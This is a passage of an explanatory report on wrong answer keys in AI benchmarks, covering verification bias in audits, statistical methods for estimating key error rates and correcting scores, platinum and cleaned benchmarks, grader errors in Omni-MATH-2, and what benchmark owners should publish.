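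SAR-Agent would have lower precision on a cleaner benchmark. It flagged up to 46 of the 235 sound questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, or about 20%, and caught about 87% of the faulty ones. At the same rates, on 1,000 questions of which 50 were faulty, it would flag about 43 faulty questions and 186 sound ones, and its precision would fall to 19%. The experts would spend most of their time on false alarms. It might raise fewer false alarms on a benchmark with simpler queries, but nobody has tested this.

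Precision also leaves out the errors that a method misses. In Land and Bikel's audit, 81% of the 874 flagged items were faulty, or about 710, as were 3% of the other 18,290, or about 550. The audit therefore flagged only a little over half of the faulty items.

### Verification bias

Verification bias is the error in an estimate that comes from re-checking only some kinds of items. Audits that re-check only the items where models disagree with the key are prone to it, because they miss wrong keys that the models agree with. Yue and Vance undercounted MMLU's wrong keys for this reason. Nahum and colleagues also kept the existing label wherever their group of models agreed with it. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller did not check unflagged items either, so they describe their error rates as lower bounds.

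The estimate of *e* is then too low and the estimated ceiling too high. Comparisons between models can also be biased, especially if one of the models chose the items to check. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 100 of them with wrong keys. Two equally good models, A and B, each answer 90% of the other 900 questions correctly. On the wrong-key items, each model gives the right answer 63% of the time, repeats the key's mistake 30% of the time and gives some other wrong answer 7% of the time, independently of the other model.

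An auditor now checks only the questions that A failed and corrects the 70 wrong keys among them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the original key | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Score after the partial correction | 90.3% | 86.3% |
| True accuracy | 87.3% | 87.3% |

The audit has created a 4-point gap between two equal models. A keeps its marks on the 30 questions where its answer matches a wrong key, because nobody checked those keys. B is marked wrong on most of those 30 questions, often for correct answers, and also loses the marks it had gained by matching the 70 wrong keys that the audit corrected.

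Nahum and colleagues' results may include a bias of this kind. They scored nine models on the original and corrected labels, using a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4, one of the four models that chose which labels to check, rose from third place to first as its score went from 0.81 to 0.93. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on the original type of label, fell from second place to eighth. GPT-4o was not among the four, but its score also rose, from 0.81 to 0.91, so most of the improvement probably came from better labels. However, GPT-4o is closely related to GPT-4 and may share its mistakes.

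An auditor can reduce the bias by flagging items with several models that are not in the comparison and come from different developers. The auditor also has to check some unflagged items to measure how many wrong keys the flags miss.

### Estimating the share of wrong keys

The simplest way to estimate *e* is to draw *n* items at random, have competent people check every key, and count the wrong ones. If 6 of 100 are wrong, the estimate is 6%. A standard formula for the uncertainty, the Wilson interval, uses the sample share *p* and the value *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

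[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.06 and *n* = 100, this gives 2.8% to 12.5%. If an always-right solver never matches a wrong key, the accuracy ceiling is between 87.5% and 97.2%. That range is too wide to tell whether a model scoring 90% has nearly reached the ceiling. Checking 400 keys and finding 24 wrong would narrow the range for *e* to 4.1% to 8.8%.

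A sample without errors doesn't prove that every key is correct. If *n* random items contain no wrong key, the true share of wrong keys in the benchmark is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. In WorkSurface-Bench, annotators found every key correct in a sample of 200, which is still compatible with up to about 1.5% wrong keys.

A two-stage sample combines flagging with random checks. Suppose a method flags 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, and people check all 100 and find 81 wrong keys. They also check 100 of the 900 unflagged items, chosen at random, and find 3 wrong keys. The unflagged items should contain about 3% × 900 = 27 wrong keys, for a total of 108. The estimated share of wrong keys, *e*, is 10.8%, and the estimated ceiling is 89.2%. Checking only the flagged items would have given an *e* of 8.1% and a ceiling of 91.9%.

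All the sampling error comes from the unflagged items. The Wilson interval for 3 wrong keys in 100 is 1.0% to 8.5%, or 9 to 76 of the 900 items, so the interval for *e* is about 9.0% to 15.7%. With the same number of checks, a simple random sample of 200 items would give about 7.2% to 15.9% and would find only about 22 wrong keys to correct, instead of 84. Any further checks should go to the unflagged items. If 300 of them were checked and 9 had wrong keys, the interval for *e* would narrow to between 9.5% and 13.1%.

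Comparing two separate audits of the same benchmark is another way to estimate its total number of errors, using a method ecologists use to count animals. If the audits are independent, the share of the second audit's errors that the first also found estimates the first audit's detection rate. SAR-Agent and the experts who checked its reports found 228 faulty questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, including 138 (86%) of the 161 that Arcwise found. The estimated total is therefore about 228 × 161/138 = 266, close to the 263 that Jin and Zhu eventually counted. This is probably an underestimate, because both audits are more likely to find obvious errors than subtle ones.

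None of these intervals allows for mistakes by the people who check the keys. If reviewers catch a share *r* of the wrong keys and wrongly reject a share *f* of the correct ones, they will report a share *m* = *e*·*r* + (1 − *e*)·*f*, so

*e* = (*m* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*)

If the 6% in the first example came from reviewers who catch half of the wrong keys and never reject a correct one, the true share would be 12%. FrontierMath's early reviewers reported errors in about 5% of problems, and the later audit found errors in 42%, so the early reviewers caught roughly one in eight. An auditor can estimate *r* by planting known wrong keys among the items and counting how many the reviewers find.

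### Do these audits favour current models?

One objection to AI-assisted audits is that they pull the key towards the answers current models give, a risk of circularity that also affects the corrections to Humanity's Last Exam. The corrected benchmark would then partly measure agreement with the models that audited it, as a benchmark with a machine-made key does.

The usual reply is that people decide each case, and there is evidence that they don't simply approve the flags. Crowd workers rejected about half of the flags from confident learning on average, and Jin and Zhu's experts rejected 46 of SAR-Agent's 274 flags on BIRD. Corrections don't always raise scores either, since four of the 16 database agents did worse on the corrected questions. If the new answer is right, it also doesn't matter that a model suggested it.

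The reply is more convincing when the reviewers don't see the models' answers. Nahum and colleagues' two experts saw neither the stored label nor the models' answer, so the models could influence which items they judged but not how they judged them. Jin and Zhu's experts read the agent's report first. When they corrected their sample of 100 questions, they revised each one until the agent agreed with it, up to three times. The experts had the final say, but a persuasive report can lead a reviewer to overlook another defensible reading of a question.

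Human review is weakest where few people can answer the questions. Land and Bikel treated every key in GPQA as correct when they measured precision, because non-experts could not reliably judge the questions. A reviewer who could not solve a problem alone can check a model's argument for gaps, but may miss a false premise that a specialist would recognise.

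## Correcting the key or reporting the ceiling

After an audit finds faulty questions, the benchmark's owner can correct the key, rewrite the questions, accept more than one answer, drop the questions or retire the benchmark. Each choice affects comparisons between models differently.

Correcting the key is the repair that takes the least work when the question itself is clear. The owner replaces the wrong answer and re-scores the models' existing answers, as Philippov and colleagues did for the word-sense test. Nobody has to run a model again, so any change in the ranking comes from the key alone. But the new answer may also be wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) re-checked 100 maths questions that the MMLU-Redux experts had also checked. The two teams disagreed about one, and the paper concluded that an expert had replaced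 a correct answer with a wrong one.

Questions that are ambiguous or missing information have to be reworded. The models' stored answers then no longer apply, so every model has to answer the new versions. Some older models may no longer be available, and models don't give the same answer on every run, so scores can change for reasons unrelated to the repair. When Jin and Zhu corrected a benchmark, the gap between two database agents changed, mostly because of the rewording.

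A benchmark's owner can instead keep an ambiguous question and accept every defensible answer. This raises the ceiling without rerunning the models. However, an overly generous list of accepted answers gives credit for wrong ones, and a list compiled from a few models' answers may omit another model's correct answer, which then gets no credit.

Dropping a question also needs no new run, but it changes the mix of questions that remain. Retiring the benchmark means later scores can't be compared with earlier ones, and the replacement may be no better, as OpenAI found when it withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after five months.

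### How dropping disputed questions favours the models that disputed them

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, of which 700 are easy, 250 are hard and 50 have wrong keys. Two equally good models, A and B, each answer all of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones correctly, independently of each other, and neither ever matches a wrong key. An auditor uses only A's answers to find disputes.

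| | Questions left | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 1,000 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Auditor drops only the wrong-key items | 950 | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Auditor drops every question that A failed | 850 | 100% | 92.9% |

A failed 150 questions, but only 50 of them had wrong keys. The other 100 were hard questions that A got wrong. Dropping all 150 gives A a perfect score. It also makes the test easier, because the share of hard questions among those with correct keys falls from 26% to 18%, so B's score rises from 89.5% to 92.9%. The 7-point gap between these two equal models comes entirely from dropping the questions A failed.

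Using both models to find disputes would not remove the bias. If the auditor drops every question that either model failed, both models score 100% on the 790 that remain, while a third model of the same ability would score about 95%.

Dropping a question only when every member of the panel disagrees with the key removes the bias among the members. The 69 MMLU questions that Yue and Vance flagged, as EconoTimes reported, met this condition. None of the models had earned a mark on them, so dropping them would raise each of their scores by 1.3% of its value and leave the order unchanged. Correcting the key is still better here, because the right answer could be settled for nearly all of the questions, so there is no reason to discard them.

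### Platinum benchmarks

Vendrow and colleagues at MIT call a benchmark "platinum" if its makers have cleaned it so carefully that a model can score 100%. An earlier workshop paper, *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability*, covered ten benchmarks, and the 2025 version covers fifteen. The team chose older, easier benchmarks that developers had largely stopped using because the best models scored around 90% to 95% and most people blamed the remaining errors on the answer keys.

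They took a subset of questions from each benchmark, often at random, and gave them to several leading models. They then read every question that at least one model had missed. Of these, they corrected the ones with wrong stored answers and removed the ones that contradicted themselves, lacked information or allowed several answers.

| Type of question | Benchmarks | Original questions | Removed | Key corrected | Left |
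|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 6 | 1,312 | 76 | 7 | 1,236 |
| Logic | 3 | 600 | 9 | 0 | 591 |
| Tables | 1 | 200 | 27 | 3 | 173 |
| Reading | 3 | 750 | 193 | 16 | 557 |
| What a pronoun refers to | 1 | 200 | 5 | 0 | 195 |
| Photographs | 1 | 600 | 352 | Not counted | 248 |

The team rewrote all the labels for the photographs in a new format. Among the other questions, it removed 310 and corrected only 26 keys. Platinum benchmarks are therefore made mostly by dropping questions. They avoid the bias in the example above because people decided what to drop and kept clear questions that models got wrong.

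A smaller bias remains because nobody read the questions on which every model matched the key, and some of those may be ambiguous. A later model that chooses the other reading would lose a mark. Vendrow and colleagues hand-checked every error they report, so anyone who adds a new model should hand-check its errors too.

On a cleaned benchmark, errors are the model's own, and the measured gap between two models is the true gap on the remaining questions. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, the models averaged 18.8 errors on 300 questions before cleaning and 4.3 on 273 afterwards. On GSM8K, the average fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the errors that developers might have blamed on the answer key were real model mistakes. On the pronoun test, the average fell only from 16.6 to 15.0.

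The cleaned sets are small, so a model with a perfect score may still make errors on similar questions. If it answers 150 questions without an error, its error rate on such questions could still be as high as about 2%.

The remaining errors showed that strong models of January 2025 failed in consistent ways. In one question, stirring coffee with a pen is a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and the model has to identify what "it" refers to. Most of the models chose the pen, including o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

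Vendrow and colleagues also wrote new questions to test whether two of the error patterns held more generally. When they asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small named the first event more than 85% of the time. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to round up whole numbers. When asked how many six-seat buses 4,422 students need, for example, it calculated 737 but answered 738. It made this mistake 20% of the time when the correct answer was a prime number. On an uncleaned benchmark, mistakes like these are hard to tell apart from errors in the answer key.

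### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark of 544 easy questions about text and pictures, arranged in 136 families of four (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. A model solves a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, so one wrong answer out of 16 fails the family.

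The design makes wrong keys more likely and more harmful than usual. Each family is built from a seed question, and a question qualified as a seed only if at least one of five models answered it wrong at least once in four attempts. Like the filter for Humanity's Last Exam, this requirement raises the share of wrong keys.

Human raters provided another check on the answer key. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that at least three of four independent raters answered every seed question in the final set correctly, and that raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. Each rater who independently reaches the stored answer helps confirm it, since the questions need no specialist knowledge. If each rater had a 5% chance of repeating a slip in the key, the chance that at least three of the four would repeat it is about 1 in 2,000. The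 check is weaker for misleading pictures. If half of all people misread a picture in the same way as the question's writer, the wrong key would pass 31% of the time.

The reported check covers only the 136 seed questions. The other 408 are variations that change the wording, objects or layout, so they need their own answers. If one of the four keys in a family is wrong, even a model that answers every question correctly fails the family. If a share *e* of the keys is wrong and the errors fall at random, the ceiling for families is (1 − *e*)⁴, which is 96.1% for *e* = 1% and 92.2% for *e* = 2%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 92.4% of the families, so an error rate of 2% in the keys could account for all of its failures.

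Astra's score also implies that at most 7.6% of the families, or about ten, have a wrong key, unless Astra repeated some of the key's mistakes. Wrong keys can therefore explain at most 7.6 points of any model's failures. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, so most of their failures must be real mistakes. It is less certain whether Astra still makes mistakes on these questions.

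DeepMind calculated its confidence intervals by resampling whole families 10,000 times (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). These intervals allow for luck in the choice of families but not for wrong keys. DeepMind keeps 432 questions private to limit leaks into training data, so outsiders can check only the other 112. It is also running a contest, until 15 December, for everyday questions that current models get wrong. The submissions will need at least the same human check, because they too are selected for model failure.

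### Correcting the score from a small verified sample

An owner who can't afford to check every key can have experts verify a random sample and use it to correct a model's score on the whole benchmark. One way to do this is prediction-powered inference, which Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, analyse for cases where a cheap source of marks, such as a model, stands in for experts. An unverified key is also a cheap source of marks. If experts verify *n* questions and *N* questions remain unverified, then

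corrected score = (score on the *N* unverified questions) + (true score − key's score on the *n* verified questions)

The second part measures how far the key misjudges this particular model.

Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 questions and a model scores 81% on 1,800 of them under the unverified key. Experts check the other 200, chosen at random, and find 20 wrong keys. The model answered 162 of the 180 sound items correctly. On the 20 items with wrong keys, it was right 18 times and matched the wrong key twice. Its true score on the sample is therefore 180/200 = 90%, compared with 164/200 = 82% under the unverified key. Adding this 8-point difference to the 81% gives a corrected benchmark score of 89%.

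#### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Epidemiologists have used a similar correction since the 1970s to work out how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test. It is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Let *p* be the chance that a correct answer is marked correct, *q* the chance that a wrong answer is marked wrong, *s* the measured score and *b* the true score. The measured score is *s* = *b*·*p* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*), so

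*b* = (*s* + *q* − 1)/(*p* + *q* − 1)

A version of this formula also corrects an audit's error rate for reviewers' mistakes. In the example, *p* = 162/180 = 90% and *q* = 18/20 = 90%, which gives *b* = (0.81 + 0.90 − 1)/0.80 = 88.8%. The result depends strongly on *p*. With 180 correct answers in the sample, the true *p* could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 94%, and the corrected score would then range from about 94% down to 84%.

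Neither correction carries over from one model to another. A model that shares the key's mistakes has a lower *q* than its rivals, so using their *q* would leave its score too high. However, the experts only need to verify the keys to 200 questions once, because the same keys can be used to mark any model's answers.

#### How much the unverified questions add

The 200 verified questions give an unbiased score on their own, so the other 1,800 are useful only if they make the estimate more precise. The variance of the prediction-powered estimate is

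Var(key's marks)/*N* + Var(true marks − key's marks)/*n*

In the example, the difference between the true marks and the key's marks has a variance of 0.094, while the true marks alone have a variance of 0.090. The correction is therefore slightly less precise than ignoring the 1,800 unverified questions altogether. A weighted average of the two estimates solves this problem. The best weight for the prediction-powered estimate is

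λ = Cov(true marks, key's marks) / [(1 + *n*/*N*) × Var(key's marks)]

which is 0.44 here.

| Method | Estimated score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified key, all 2,000 questions | 81.1% | ± 1.7 points |
| 200 verified questions only | 90.0% | ± 4.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 89.0% | ± 4.6 points |
| Weighted average | 89.6% | ± 3.3 points |

Scoring against the unverified key gives the narrowest interval, but that interval is centred about 9 points too low. The weighted average is as precise as an estimate from about 308 verified questions, so using the 1,800 unverified questions saves the experts about 108 checks.

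Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method that uses only the marks can beat this weighted average. Adding unverified questions, however many, reduces the number of verified questions needed by at most a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the true marks and the key's marks. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half when the key's marks are right at least half the time but no more often than the model is. A frontier model may be better than whoever made the key, and in that case 200 verified questions combined with any number of unverified ones give at most the precision of 400 verified questions.

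The limit is much higher when the key is more accurate than the model. If a model is right 85% of the time and the key marks 98% of both its right and its wrong answers correctly, 200 verified questions can be worth up to 1,400. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers, Dorner and colleagues cut the number of verified questions needed by more than half only when the best current models judged much weaker ones.

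The correction is needed even when marks from an unverified key usually agree with the true marks. If 90% of the marks are right for every model, the errors could all favour one model and count against another, so only gaps of more than 20 points are guaranteed to have the right order. Guaranteeing the order for gaps of more than 2 points would take 99% agreement. These are worst cases, but when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, to write a key for scoring the ten leading models, the ranking changed substantially.

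Errors in the key can even reverse the ranking completely. If a model writes the key for two-option questions, and every tested model is right wherever the key is right, then the tested models' scores differ only on the questions where the key is wrong. Each correct answer to those questions loses a mark, so the most accurate model scores lowest.

### The grader as a second source of wrong marks

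A grader that misreads answers gives wrong marks even when the key is correct. In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) cleaned Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 olympiad problems, and then used it to compare two graders. A mathematician read every problem twice and edited 647. The team tagged 247 as unsuitable for a grader that compares only final answers, mainly because they asked for a proof or an estimate or depended on a picture. The other 4,181 problems form the main set of Omni-MATH-2.

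Two graders marked the same answers from five models. One was Omni-Judge, a small model that Omni-MATH's makers had trained to grade answers, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

| Model | Score with Omni-Judge | Score with GPT-5 mini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% (3rd) | 89.9% (1st) | +6.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% (1st) | 86.9% (2nd) | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% (2nd) | 84.5% (3rd) | +1.1 |
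| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% (4th) | 83.0% (4th) | +5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% (5th) | 79.3% (5th) | +4.4 |

Changing the grader turned Gemini's 3.6-point deficit against Kimi into a 3.1-point lead. The two graders also disagreed more on harder problems.

GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge gave GPT-5 similar scores but disagreed on 338 of its answers, or 8%. The scores differ by only 1.1 points, or about 44 answers, so GPT-5 mini must have accepted roughly 190 answers that Omni-Judge rejected and rejected roughly 150 that Omni-Judge accepted.

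Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements. Fourteen came from faults in the benchmark, including 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it did not recognise that two expressions were equal. In one case, the only difference was an unsimplified fraction. GPT-5 mini is the better grader here, though Ballon and colleagues don't claim that it is always right.

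A competent grader can also enforce a wrong key more strictly. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The reference answer lists four pairs, but there are more, such as 9 and 2, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a general equation that covers them all. GPT-5 mini, a grader instructed to treat the reference answer as correct, rejected GPT-5's answer. Omni-Judge accepted it, apparently by accident. LoCoMo's lenient judge also raises the ceiling by accepting answers that don't match the key.

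Ballon and colleagues did not check the reference answers systematically, so the share of wrong ones in Omni-MATH-2 is unknown. If the sample is typical, about 37 of GPT-5's 338 disputed answers (0.9% of the set) involve a wrong or incomplete reference answer. Any wrong reference answers on problems where the two graders agreed would add to that.

GPT-5 said that 28 of the 61 problems that need a picture lacked enough information to solve, and the mathematicians agreed. Of the two graders, GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. Another problem asks for the smallest positive integer that appears in none of the questions at a 2023 contest. GPT-5 answered correctly, which suggests that it had seen the contest in training.

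The verified-sample method can correct for errors in the grader as well as the key if experts mark the model's actual answers instead of only checking the stored ones. The experts then have to read each new model's answers, so reusing the key no longer saves them work.

### What to report beside a score

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that nobody should publish a leaderboard "without an audit trail". The trail should record how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the owner did to limit leaks into training data, and how much uncertainty remains. The leaderboard should also show a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

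For a benchmark with wrong keys, the most useful figures are the estimated error rate, its interval and the ceiling. In the example with 200 randomly sampled and verified questions, a full report would give the model's score of 81.1% on the original key, its corrected score of 89.6% (plus or minus 3.3 points), the key's error rate of 10% (95% interval 6.6% to 14.9%), and the ceiling of 90% (85.1% to 93.4%) for a solver that never matches a wrong key. Readers could then see that 81.1% is much closer to the ceiling than to a perfect score.

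Reporting scores on both the old and the cleaned set lets readers compare new results with earlier ones and see which models had benefited from the mistakes, as SANDWiCH had on the word-sense test. The questions, the key and the grader each need a version number, since changing only the grader changed the Omni-MATH-2 results.

Results for each item are the most valuable thing a benchmark owner can publish, because others can use them to test whether a gap between two models is larger than chance and to re-score every model when someone finds another wrong key. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published the findings of its two SWE-bench audits but not its labels for individual tasks. With those labels, anyone could count how many of the 82 flawed SWE-bench Verified tasks each model passes, and measure *w* directly instead of estimating it from the total score.

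| Benchmark | What its owner or auditor publishes | What outsiders still lack |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI's counts and types of flaws | Labels for individual tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | All 2,500 public questions, and the exact version of the grader | Scores on the private questions |
| FrontierMath | A new version number, and a changelog with the number of corrected problems | Most of the problems, which are private |
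| Humanity's First Exam | Intervals that account for families, and 112 questions | The other 432 questions |
| Platinum benchmarks | Counts of removed and corrected questions for each set, and code | A check of questions on which every model matched the key |
| Omni-MATH-2 | The revised problems and their tags, and scores under two graders | A systematic check of the reference answers |

The entry for Humanity's Last Exam comes from Scale AI, which runs a leaderboard for it. The company uses a dated snapshot of o3-mini as its grader and says it does not currently report scores on the private set. Those scores would help show whether models learned the public questions in training.

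Developers' own benchmarks are the hardest to assess. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 73.1% on its "Expert-SWE (Internal)" benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. According to Ganhotra, the announcement included no results for other companies' models and no information about how the tasks were vetted. He argues that internal benchmarks should meet the same standard as public ones. Without an error rate, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether wrong keys shrank or inflated the 4.6-point gain.

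Owners have a good reason to keep some questions private, since published answers can end up in training data. They can still publish how many keys they checked, how they chose them, who checked them and how many were wrong. They can also release each model's marks by question number without releasing the questions. Other researchers could then compare models question by question and re-score them after a correction, although they would still have to trust the owner about which keys are wrong.
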